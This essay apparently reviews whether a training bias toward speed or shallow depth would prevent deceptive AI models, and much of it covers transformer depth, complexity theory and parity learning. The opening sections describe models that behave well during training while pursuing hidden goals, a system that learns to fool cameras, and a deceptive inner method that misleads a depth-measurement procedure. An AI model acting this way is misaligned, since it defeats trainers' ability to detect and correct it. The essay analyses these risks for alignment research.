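Carlsmith points out that a deceptive model's extra reasoning could matter in two ways. It might take computation away from the task and so lower the model's training score, or training might favour less computation even when the score is the same. Only the second is the kind of speed prior that the minimal-depth results are supposed to support. Those results also concern serial depth, whereas the model's planning and checking could add mostly to total computation.

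A comparison of three simplified programs shows what the argument depends on:

| Program | What it stores | What it computes for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The trainers' goal | How to achieve that goal |
| Deceptive, working out its pretence each time | A simple goal of its own | How to reach its own goal in the outside world, what the trainers want, and how to provide it |
| Deceptive, with a stored pretence | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the trainers' goal |

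The program with a stored pretence needs more storage and more computation than the honest one, so a bias toward using less of either counts against it, though perhaps only slightly. The program that works out its pretence each time may need less storage than the honest one, if its own goal is simpler than the trainers' goal, but it needs more computation. Whether training favours it depends on how training trades off storage against computation. In many cases storing the trainers' goal seems better, since a network that doesn't store it has to derive it again for every input.

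The comparison leaves out a kind of dishonesty that needs no hidden goal. Suppose developers train a system to protect a diamond and judge its success from camera footage. The system might learn to fool the cameras because that earned a good score. It would be pursuing what training rewarded, without computing a second, hidden plan, so a speed prior gives no particular protection against this.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that the properties of the finished program determine which one training produces. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on which changes improve performance along the way. He leans slightly toward low path dependence but considers both possible. If path dependence is high, a model could become deceptive because the next improvement happened to lead there, even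 if an honest model would have needed less computation.

### How large the cost is, and what simplicity favours

The extra reasoning that deception requires may use only a very small share of a network's serial steps. Carlsmith gives the example of a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to behave well in training takes ten steps, and the network must finish deciding before it starts the task, deception uses about 0.1% of the steps. At the same ten steps per layer, a 100-layer network, close to the size Astral Codex Ten guessed for frontier models, would have 1,000 steps, and the share would be 1%. The share would be smaller if the network could reason about deception while working on the task, or could store its conclusion from one input to the next.

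A deceptive model may also have an advantage in simplicity. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well during training, so its goal can take very little storage, while an honest model has to represent what its trainers want. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small, because a capable model already represents concepts such as honesty to understand the world. He estimates that representing such a goal would take at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's parameters. A saving of 0.0001% in parameters would then have to outweigh a saving of 0.1% in computation, which he finds implausible.

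Carlsmith's estimate compares a share of parameters with a share of serial steps, but nothing establishes that training gives equal weight to the same percentage of each. He calls the estimate initial and hazy. He concludes that the loss in speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both may be too small to affect the outcome of training. Other choices, such as how much text a model may write before it answers or when to stop training, could easily have larger effects.

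A stronger speed prior would not be enough on its own, because the fastest program for a fixed set of training examples may just be a table of the correct answers, which needs hardly any computation but is useless for new inputs. *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes this point and concludes that a useful speed prior also needs a substantial preference for simplicity. But that preference might favour the deceptive program with a simple goal. Preventing deception this way therefore requires a preference for simplicity that is strong enough to rule out the table but weak enough not to favour the deceptive program.

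Hubinger expects the balance to move in the wrong direction as developers build larger models. According to Carlsmith's summary, Hubinger reasons that a larger network has more computation available, so it can run simpler algorithms for longer. He also cites double descent, a pattern in which error on new data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls as it grows further. If picking the smallest model that fits the data amounts to a bias toward speed, that bias selects a model at the peak in error. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has replied that current models do not fit their training data, so it is unclear how the pattern applies to them.

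### Fast programs that run slower ones

A speed prior might favour deception even if deception itself is slow, because a program can search for other programs and run them. The argument concerns minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that solve a given set of tasks. If there are only a few fixed tasks, the smallest circuit may contain a fast, specialized method for each. With enough varied tasks, storing all these methods would make the circuit too large, and a circuit that searches for a suitable method for each new task may be smaller.

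The speed prior then applies to the search and the chosen method together, not to the chosen method alone. Suppose a specialized method solves a puzzle in 10 operations but takes 1,000 to find, while a general method solves it in 200 and takes 50 to find. The totals are 1,010 and 250 operations respectively, so a prior that favours the fastest program overall favours the program that runs the slower method.

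Quick searches tend to find simple methods because they are the easiest to find. If simplicity favours methods with a hidden goal, a fast outer program could end up running a deceptive inner method. The 2022 review of the speed prior treats this as the main obstacle to using speed against deception. It considers penalizing the inner method's running time separately. This would mean retraining the network to stop just before that method begins, then subtracting the retrained network's running time from the original's. According to the review, a deceptive method that understood this procedure could cause it to misidentify where the method begins.

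The minimal circuits argument shows that the fastest program for a set of tasks can be deceptive. It does not establish how often gradient descent would find such a program. The inner search must also fit within the network's depth and be useful enough to justify the layers it uses.

### What the view predicts about spare layers

If training has a bias toward minimal depth, a transformer with more layers than it needs should leave the extra ones unused. Suppose networks of 40 and 80 layers learn to compute the parity of 20-symbol strings. Both are deep enough to flip a bit 20 times in a row, but they should count the 1s instead, and the answer should appear after about the same small number of layers in each. Removing most of the later layers should do little harm, as long as the network can still read out its answer. Simulating a harder machine might take more layers, but doubling the number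 available should not increase the number used. This prediction is specific to a bias toward low serial depth, since a network that minimized its total number of operations might use every layer.

If networks learned to run the sequential algorithm whenever they had enough layers, that would be strong evidence against this view and for the explanation that limited depth causes shortcuts.

Results on image classifiers match the prediction, but they do not test it against a sequential alternative, because nobody knows of a long step-by-step procedure for recognizing photographs that gives the same answers as the shallow one. Semiautomata allow that comparison, because researchers know both kinds of algorithm and roughly how many layers each requires.

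## The view that too few layers force the shortcuts

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained had fewer layers than steps to compute, so without a scratchpad they needed a shallower method whether or not training prefers one. On this view, the shortcuts in the automata experiments result from the networks having too few layers.

That much is arithmetic. How shallow a solution can be depends on the task, and a network may have room for several of them.

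### Counting layers for 100 steps

The table compares the depth of four kinds of algorithm on a 100-step procedure (sequential, associative, mixtures of the two, and counting) with the depth of networks that have 12, 32 and 80 layers.

| Method | Layers needed | 12-layer network | 32-layer network | 80-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential algorithm | 100 | Too deep | Too deep | Too deep |
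| Blocks of 2, then one block per layer | 1 + 50 = 51 | Too deep | Too deep | Fits |
| Blocks of 4, then one block per layer | 2 + 25 = 27 | Too deep | Fits | Fits |
| Blocks of 16, then one block per layer | 4 + 7 = 11 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Associative algorithm | 7 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Counting (parity and similar machines only) | 1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

None of these networks can run the sequential algorithm, not even the 80-layer one, which is slightly deeper than GLM-5.2. So a lack of layers explains why a network of this size doesn't flip a bit 100 times to compute parity. It doesn't explain why the network counts, because a 12-layer network also has enough layers for the associative algorithm and for blocks of 16. Something else about training must determine which of these methods the network learns.

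The explanation also gets weaker as networks get deeper. The 51-layer method takes 50 dependent steps, so it is hardly a shortcut, and an 80-layer network has enough layers to run it. If such a network counts instead, a shortage of layers is not the reason.

Even the limit of one step per layer is not strict, since a wide network can process its input in chunks. In the S5 task each input is one of eight rearrangements, so there are only 64 possible pairs of inputs, and a network that handled one pair per layer would need 50 layers for 100 steps. A 12-layer network would have to handle nine inputs per layer and store results for 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible sequences. Depth therefore constrains shallow networks much more than deep ones.

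Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can be used to determine which machines have a solution whose depth stays fixed as sequences get longer, provided that one widely believed conjecture holds. Counting, for example, has such a solution.

### Circuits that count

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, here built from simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is still the length of its longest path, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method that works for every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists study how fast depth and size grow with input length.

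An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in another version, if at most k are. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a size that grows at most polynomially with input length.

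Parity is in TC0. For eight bits, the first layer of threshold gates tests whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two and so on, and whether it contains at most one, at most two and so on. The second layer combines "at least five" and "at most five" into "exactly five", and does the same for one, three and seven. The last layer is a single OR gate that takes those four results. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 contains five 1s, so the "exactly five" gate outputs 1 and the OR gate does too, which means the count is odd. A string of 1,000 bits needs more gates but the same three layers. Threshold gates are essential here. Liu and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity with constant depth and polynomial size.

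Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0. They assume that the vector at each position uses a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. This is enough to record that position and point to a few others, but not enough to store the whole input.

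The proof turns most of the transformer into lookup tables. A vector of 2 log₂ n bits has only n² possible values. For 1,024 tokens, that is 20 bits and about a million values. A circuit can then compute any function of one vector using three layers of gates, with NOT gates first, then one AND gate for each possible value, then one OR gate for each output bit. The score for how much one position attends to another depends on two vectors, so its table is larger, but the size is still polynomial in n.

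Only the weighted sum in the attention stage involves all n positions at once, and threshold circuits can add n numbers of this precision in constant depth. If a is the depth of the adding circuit, a transformer of L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)L.

The number of tokens does not appear, though it does appear as log₂ S in the serial depth formula from Sheffield and colleagues. That is because they count operations that each take two numbers, whereas a threshold gate takes any number of inputs.

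Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest that the limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can represent, though they say they have no evidence for this. Such a limit would resemble a speed prior by excluding slow algorithms, but it would not favor any of the remaining algorithms over the others.

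### Why five objects are harder than four

NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. It contains TC0. It also contains the simulation of every semiautomaton, because the associative algorithm merges two lists with a fixed number of gates and needs log₂ T rounds for T steps.

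Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, composing permutations of five objects is one of those problems, because it is NC1-complete, meaning that a constant-depth method for it would give one for everything in NC1.

The reason is that a sequence of rearrangements can carry out logic. Take five objects in positions 1 to 5 and two rearrangements, F and G. F moves the object in each position one place to the right and the last object to the front. G moves the object in position 1 to 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, the one in 4 to 2 and the one in 2 to 1. The blog Computational Complexity (2008) uses this pair to explain the result. Apply F, then G, then undo F, then undo G:

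| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After F | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| After G | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After undoing F | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After undoing G | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Every object ends up somewhere new. Now suppose F and its undoing happen only if a bit x is 1, and G and its undoing happen only if a bit y is 1. If x is 0, only G and its undoing remain, so every object returns to its place. The same happens if y is 0. The objects end up out of place only if both bits are 1, so the sequence computes "x AND y".

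The final arrangement also moves all five objects around a single cycle, as F and G do, so after relabeling it can serve as the F or the G in a larger sequence. A NOT takes one extra rearrangement that swaps the meanings of "moved" and "returned", and an OR can be built from ANDs and NOTs. A circuit of any depth can therefore be turned into a sequence of rearrangements, and each level of AND or OR gates makes the sequence at most four times longer. A circuit with 1,024 inputs and a depth of ten becomes a sequence of at most 4¹⁰ = 1,024² rearrangements, or about a million. In general, a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length.

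Barrington (1986) proved this result in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, refuting an earlier conjecture. In his version, a program reads input bits one at a time, can reread a bit any number of times, and stores only which of five states it is in. Polynomial-size programs of this kind can solve exactly the problems in NC1. For example, they can determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s, even though five states seem far too few to keep a count.

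With fewer than five objects, enough nesting always cancels the sequence's effect. For three objects, applying the sequence to two swaps can produce a rotation, which moves all three objects around a circle. Applying it to two rotations always returns every object to its place, because their order makes no difference. The effect therefore disappears at the second level of nesting with three objects, and at the third with four. Mathematicians call such systems of rearrangements solvable. With five objects, the effect can persist at every level, even if every rearrangement is equal to an even number of swaps, as in A5.

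Liu and colleagues combine these facts into a lower bound. They call a semiautomaton non-solvable if its moves include a non-solvable system of rearrangements, as those of S5 and A5 do. Simulating a non-solvable semiautomaton is NC1-complete, but a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its depth is constant, its width grows polynomially with input length and its precision grows logarithmically. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no such transformer can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton for all sufficiently long inputs.

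Non-solvable problems can look ordinary. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a text that lists swaps of numbered balls and then asks where ball 5 ended up. Answering correctly for every possible list requires solving the S5 problem. They also prove that tracking a chessboard is NC1-complete if each move is recorded only as the square a piece left and the square it reached.

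### Machines with a fixed-depth solution

Solvable machines have constant-depth solutions. In 1965 Krohn and Rhodes proved that every semiautomaton can be broken into elementary parts, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. A solvable machine needs only two kinds of part, a counter that keeps a remainder, like the count modulo 2 in parity, and a memory unit that stores the last value written to it. The parts form a chain, and each part receives the original input and the states of the parts before it.

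Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can run either kind of part. It runs a counter in the same way as parity. For a memory unit, attention picks out the most recent position at which something was written. The number of parts in the chain depends on the machine, not the length of the input, so the transformer's depth doesn't depend on input length either. The two counts that solve the car on a circle are a small example of such a chain.

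A constant depth can still be large. The general bound is proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For the row of nine cells, this is about 257 before any constant factor, while the special-purpose algorithm needs two attention layers. The general bound on width is much worse because it contains a term that is doubly exponential in the number of states. The general bounds are worst-case figures, but for 100 steps, a guarantee of a few hundred layers is less useful than the sequential algorithm, which needs 100.

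The theorem also provides no method for finding the parts. Liu and colleagues point out that related search problems are very hard in the worst case, so they find it remarkable that gradient descent succeeded.

### What the theorems imply at ordinary lengths

The distinction between solvable and non-solvable machines matters little in practice for inputs of ordinary length. Even for S5, a 12-layer network can run the associative algorithm on 4,096 steps. The algorithm needs 17 layers for 131,072 steps and 20 for a million. The lower bound implies that a network of fixed depth must fail on S5 once the input is long enough, but an 80-layer network can run the algorithm on inputs of up to about 10²⁴ steps.

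So the finding that 16-layer networks learned S5 on sequences of 100 symbols does not contradict the theory, and it is not evidence against the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a transformer would have to generalize perfectly to harder instances than those in its training data to provide such evidence.

The networks were also wide enough. To follow five objects, each list in the associative algorithm needs only five entries, one for each position. In Liu and colleagues' construction, an MLP with about 100 hidden units can merge two such lists, and their networks had vectors of length 512. An eight-layer network was therefore large enough to solve S5 at 100 steps, but training did not succeed with fewer than 13 layers. This suggests that, at this scale, the difficulty of training a network to use its layers matters more than the limits of what its layers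 can represent.

The precision assumption is another reason for caution. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof treats the ratio of the number of bits in a vector to log₂ n as a constant, where n is the number of tokens. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, and log₂ n is 10 for 1,024 tokens, so the constant is above 6,500. The lookup tables in the proof would then have more than 1,024^6,500 entries. That is still polynomial in n, so the theorem holds, but it gives no useful information about what the network can do with 1,024 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results do not rule out a practical transformer solving difficult problems when n is relatively small.

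They also list harder problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve perfectly, assuming that TC0 is smaller than certain other complexity classes. One is AI planning, though this limit, like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, does not apply to small planning problems. The assumption is also unproven, because, as Merrill and colleagues note, nobody has shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC0.

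A network may also not need an exact solution. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) examines how large the errors are when a state-space model attempts a task it cannot represent exactly. State-space models are an alternative to transformers in which each layer updates a running state by a rule simple enough to compute in parallel. In the most restricted kind, the order of a layer's updates does not affect the result. Stacking layers makes the network sensitive to order, because a later layer can respond to the states of earlier ones. Heo and colleagues show that k layers can exactly represent a system whose dependence on order disappears after k levels of the nesting described above.

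For systems where it never disappears, they show that the error of a suitable k-layer network over a short stretch of input scales with ε to the power 2ᵏ, where ε is a number below 1 that measures how strongly the inputs act on the state during that stretch. If ε is 0.5, this is 0.25 for one layer, 0.06 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.00002 for four. The errors build up over longer inputs, but each extra layer reduces them sharply. A network could therefore do well on a non-solvable task at moderate lengths without having a correct algorithm for it.

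Heo and colleagues also prove that log₂ T + 1 layers are enough to process any sequence of up to T symbols exactly. That is eight layers for 128 symbols, close to the seven that the associative algorithm takes. However, their construction needs a state whose size grows, in the worst case, like nᵀ/T for n possible inputs. With eight inputs and 100 steps, this is about 2 × 10⁸⁸. The transformer version avoids this growth because its MLPs merge the lists at every layer. Theoretical results about depth are easy to misread if they leave out the width, because real networks are limited in both.

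### How written steps lift the limit

The TC0 result covers a single forward pass. A model that writes a chain of thought reads its own earlier output, which Merrill and Sabharwal state falls outside their formal setup. When the model computes one step per pass, as in the scratchpad experiment, each pass needs only a fixed number of layers regardless of input length, so S5 becomes no harder than parity.

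A network can also divide the work between its layers and the text it writes. A written state works like one more list, which sends every possible starting state to the state that the model wrote. A network with four merging layers can combine 16 lists in one pass, so it can take the written state and the next 15 symbols and write the resulting state. It then needs seven passes for 100 steps, and the longest chain of dependent layers is 4 × 7 = 28. The chain is seven layers for the associative algorithm in a single pass and at least 100 for one step per pass. Developers who want to know how much serial reasoning stays hidden would look at the four layers between one written state and the next.

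In theory, a chain of thought can take a network beyond TC0 only if its length grows faster than log n, where n is the input length. If the network always writes the same fixed number of tokens, its total depth is still constant, so it can solve only problems in TC0. The same is true if the number of tokens grows in proportion to log n. With 2 log₂ n tokens and two choices for each, there are only n² possible texts, or about a million for an input of 1,024 tokens. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can examine all of them at the same time, checking whether every token in each text is the one the network would have written at that point. If the network always writes its top choice, exactly one text passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. To get beyond TC0, the network also has to use what it writes, which the scratchpad networks may not have done without a recency bias.

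### What this view predicts

If networks learn shortcuts only because they have too few layers for anything else, then a network with enough layers or enough recurrence should learn the sequential algorithm. The complexity results do not establish this prediction, because they show what a network of a given depth can represent, not whether training will find it. This view also requires assuming that a step-by-step solution is the natural one to learn, perhaps because the transition rule is short and each layer can do the same small computation.

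Recurrent networks seem to support the prediction. Merrill and colleagues tested several architectures on permutation composition and found that simple recurrent networks learned it with one layer, while transformers and common state-space models with a fixed number of layers did not. To rule out the number of states as an explanation, they compared three tasks with 60 states each: A5, a solvable group in which order matters, and addition modulo 60.

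The common state-space models read their input in order and keep a running state, yet they failed the task. Merrill and colleagues prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate these models too, because each state is a sum of contributions from earlier inputs, which a circuit can compute in parallel. When they changed the update rule so that the current input determined how the old state was transformed, one layer learned the task. So recurrence helps if each new state depends on the last one in a way that no shallow computation can reproduce.

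A 12-layer transformer cannot run a 100-step sequential method, and a one-layer recurrent network cannot run a shallow parallel one, so neither shows which method training tends to produce when both are possible. Testing this requires a network that could run both, such as a 120-layer transformer on 100-step inputs or a 40-layer one on 20-step inputs.

In such a network, the depth explanation predicts that the state after each step will appear in order through the layers, with roughly one new state per layer. Doubling the number of steps should double the number of layers the network uses. The method should also change when the steps outnumber the layers, so a 40-layer network trained on 30-step sequences should learn the sequential algorithm, while an identical network trained on 100-step sequences should learn a shortcut. A bias toward minimal depth predicts the shortcut in both networks.

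The training data for this comparison would have to contain only short sequences. A network trained on a mixture of lengths needs a shortcut for the long sequences, and that shortcut also works on the short ones. If a 40-layer network uses one method for both, it will take the shortcut even on a 30-step sequence, and this would not show that it prefers faster computation. Language models learn from text that contains procedures of many lengths, so a shortcut on a short problem is weak evidence that they prefer faster computation.

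## The view that gradient descent finds what is easiest to learn

A 120-layer transformer is deep enough to compute the parity of 100 bits in 100 sequential steps. Training might still never produce that solution, even without a preference for fast algorithms, because gradient descent only finds solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements. On this view, trained networks compute in parallel because the parallel solution is easier to reach.

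The view depends on distinguishing three questions: whether any setting of the weights carries out a given algorithm, what share of all possible settings does so (its volume in weight space), and whether gradient descent reaches such a setting from where it starts. The complexity results about TC0 and NC1 concern only the first. A variant of the parity task shows that volume doesn't always predict whether gradient descent will reach a solution.

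### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

In the sparse parity problem, a network sees strings of n bits, and the label is the parity of only k of them, at positions the network has to discover. If the relevant bits are 2, 5 and 9, a learner that outputs the parity of bits 2 and 5 is right whenever bit 9 is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1. It scores 50%, the same as if it had used bits 1 and 3 or guessed at random. Only the parity of all three relevant bits scores higher, at 100%.

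Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, express this as a fact about correlations. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set S of bits is their product, χ_S(x). Over random strings x,

average of χ_S(x) · χ_S′(x) = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise.

This makes parity hard for any method that learns from averages. Computer scientists describe such methods with the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples and receives only averages of chosen quantities over the data, each with a small error. A query about the wrong set of bits returns roughly zero, which gives almost no information about the right set, so the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to nᵏ. Three relevant bits out of 50 could be any of 19,600 sets. About 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one, because each rules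 out about half of the remaining sets. Gradient descent cannot easily use that information, since each step follows an average over a batch of examples.

If the labels contain no errors, parity can be learned in polynomial time without gradient descent, because each example is a linear equation about which bits matter and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that parity is hard to learn from averaged gradients without intermediate labels. They also point out that parity can therefore get harder to learn as the number of examples grows. A larger sample brings the correlations between different parities closer to zero, so the averaged gradient carries less information about which one is correct.

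Gradient descent nevertheless solves small cases. Barak and colleagues tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, on 15 network designs and a less robust transformer setup that needed batches of at least 16 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The networks did not find the answer by random search. The chance that a random network correlates noticeably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the length of the string, and random search would have produced some unusually early successes, but Barak and colleagues saw none in a million runs. The error stayed flat for most of a run and then dropped suddenly, but the weights on the relevant bits grew throughout.

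Those weights grow because the gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones. For one simple type of neuron, this difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples. Ignoring constant factors, three relevant bits out of 50 give a difference of 1/50, which takes about 2,500 examples to detect. Five relevant bits give a difference of 1/2,500, which takes about six million. Gradient descent can therefore reach a solution with a tiny volume if the gradient points toward it, but the difference shrinks quickly as more bits matter.

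In the ordinary parity task every bit matters, so there is no hidden set of bits to find. The statistical query bound doesn't cover this case, because it only shows that every learning method fails on some parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that, for any fixed parity over enough bits, a version of gradient descent with random perturbations still fails to teach a network with one hidden layer anything meaningful.

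*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the problem in transformers to sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped. The majority of nine bits has sensitivity five on a string with five 1s, because flipping any of the 1s changes the result, and sensitivity zero on a string of nine 1s. The parity of nine bits has sensitivity nine on every string. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs, small changes to transformer weights that compute a highly sensitive function usually produce a much less sensitive one. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in very steep dips in the error. In their experiments, these dips got steeper as inputs got longer, while the dips for majority did not change significantly.

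### Credit for part of the work

Liu and colleagues nevertheless trained transformers to compute parity over 100 symbols, and their labels probably helped. The networks had to give the parity of the bits so far at every position, so each string contained a series of tasks from easy to hard. The label at position 1 depends on one bit, the label at position 2 on two bits, and so on.

Parity labels at every position reward a partly learned algorithm. Suppose the first ten layers of a deep network each perform one flip correctly, and the rest do nothing useful. On a string of 100 bits, the network gets the first ten positions right and guesses at the other 90, for an average accuracy of 55%. Now suppose another network counts the 1s, and its MLP gives the correct parity only for counts up to ten. In a random string the eleventh 1 arrives at position 22 on average, so this network gets about 21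 positions right, guesses at the rest, and scores about 60%. If the only label were the parity of the whole string, both networks would score 50%, and gradient descent would be unlikely to preserve either partial algorithm.

Liu and colleagues tested how much labels matter by training networks on sequences of 100 symbols and revealing each state with a probability that they varied. Transformers learned parity at every probability tested. On S5, their accuracy fell significantly as labels became rarer, while an LSTM stayed accurate. Hiding labels doesn't change what a network can compute, so the transformers' failures must come from learning.

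The LSTM probably did better because it applies the same transition rule at every step. For S5 with eight inputs, the rule covers 960 combinations of state and input, and a label at step 40 helps correct a rule the network has used 40 times. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so what one layer learns about combining steps does not carry over to the next.

Labels that revealed only part of the state lowered accuracy less than hidden labels did. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 16-layer transformers a label at every step showing only the first entry of the five-object arrangement. The best of 25 runs reached 99.6% on sequences of 40 symbols. The best run is a more generous measure than the averages in the hidden-label experiment, and the sequences were shorter, so the two results don't show exactly how much each kind of missing information lowers accuracy.

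### Unstable runs

Even with complete labels, success varied widely between training runs. Liu and colleagues report that performance sometimes dropped partway through training or declined after the network had done well. With sequences longer than 100 symbols, they still got good results in most settings, but training became prohibitively unstable and compute-intensive. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved results on the car-on-a-circle task but worsened them on nested brackets.

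More layers sometimes made things worse. One machine keeps three parities side by side and has eight states, so guessing scores 12.5%. Its accuracy over 20 runs, in percent, was:

| Layers | 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 99.9 | 100 | 91.7 | 80.6 |
| Median run | 60.6 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 48.4 |

A 16-layer transformer can represent anything a 10-layer one can, because the six extra layers can add nothing to the vectors. The lower scores at 13 and 16 layers must therefore come from training.

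The number of layers a solution needs is also a poor predictor of how easily training finds it. Counting solves parity in one layer, but the median two-layer network scored 83% on it. The row of nine cells takes two attention layers in theory, and the median two-layer network solved it perfectly. A speed prior ranks the solutions to a single task, so this difference between tasks doesn't refute it, but it does show that something other than the amount of computation strongly affects what transformers learn.

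The instability is evidence that training is difficult, but it cannot show that this difficulty steers networks away from step-by-step solutions, because none of these networks had enough layers to implement one.

### Tracking variables in code

The text that language models train on rarely gives a label after every step. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, built a task closer to this by writing permutation composition as logs of a Python session. Five variables hold different values, each command rearranges the values, and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. The network learns by predicting the next token of the log.

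They compared a transformer with DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. Such a network updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the current input. This operation is simple enough that hardware can process a sequence in parallel. Each DeltaNet update scales the state along one direction by a factor that lies between 0 and 1 in one version and between −1 and 1 in the other.

The negative factor matters because swapping two variables that hold a and b reverses the sign of the difference a − b and leaves the sum a + b unchanged. A factor of −1 along the direction of the difference performs the swap exactly. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference but cannot reverse its sign.

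Siems and colleagues trained all three networks, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 logs of 8 to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one, two, four or eight commands. The DeltaNet with negative factors learned the task in all five runs and still worked on logs of 128 commands with a print statement every 16. The other DeltaNet and the transformer failed. One component in the twelfth layer of the successful network set its factor to −1 almost every time. Restricting that component to positive factors ruined the network's accuracy, while restricting any other component in the layer made no difference.

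The transformer still failed after pretraining. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, on logs of 64 swaps, and its accuracy fell rapidly as the gap between print statements grew from one command to four. It never learned to follow commands that rearranged all five variables at once.

Limits on what the restricted DeltaNet can represent clearly explain its failure, but the transformer's failure is harder to interpret. The associative algorithm needs only six rounds of merging for 64 commands, so a network of moderate depth should have room for it, which suggests that the obstacle is learning. But Liu and colleagues trained their networks on at least 40 times as many sequences as these 15,000 logs, and gave them the full state at every step. More data or denser labels might have closed the gap. Siems and colleagues also caution that the effect of a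 step in real code is often hidden, for example when a swap depends on a random number. A linear recurrent network then has to track probabilities, and they give examples in which the numbers it stores shrink exponentially until it loses them.

### Random weights and the path of training

A learnability bias has two possible sources, the distribution of functions that a network computes at random initialization and the path that the optimizer takes from there.

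Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a ten-layer network that reads seven bits and answers yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated by how far a compression program could shorten its list of 128 answers. A simple function therefore took up far more of weight space than a complex one.

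They then weakened this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex functions, which doubles with each additional bit of complexity. They trained both sets of networks on half of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the wider range did much worse on the other half, so gradient descent did not make up for their weaker initial bias.

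To predict where training would end, Mingard and colleagues combined the distribution with Bayes' rule. If P(f) is the share of random weight settings that compute the function f, and P(S) is the share that fits the training set S, then the probability of ending at f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for any function f that fits the training data, and zero for the rest. Predictions on this basis closely matched what trained networks learned. If that held generally, the architecture and the initial weights would decide most of the inductive bias, and the optimizer's route would matter little.

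Random transformers seem to start far from parity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) finds that even random 12-layer transformers lean toward low-sensitivity functions much more than random one-layer LSTMs do. Parity takes up a significant share of the LSTMs' weight space, which may help explain why they learn it more easily. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely computes a function with at least some low-sensitivity strings. Parity has none, and they conclude that functions like it are unlearnable. This conclusion doesn't extend to every practical setup, since the networks trained with a label at every position learned parity on 100 symbols.

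But volume doesn't predict how long training takes. If sparse parity occupies an exponentially small share of weight space, finding it by drawing weights at random would take exponentially many attempts, and gradient descent needs far fewer steps. The Bayesian prediction also applies only to networks that have already fitted their training data, which the transformers that had trouble learning S5 had not.

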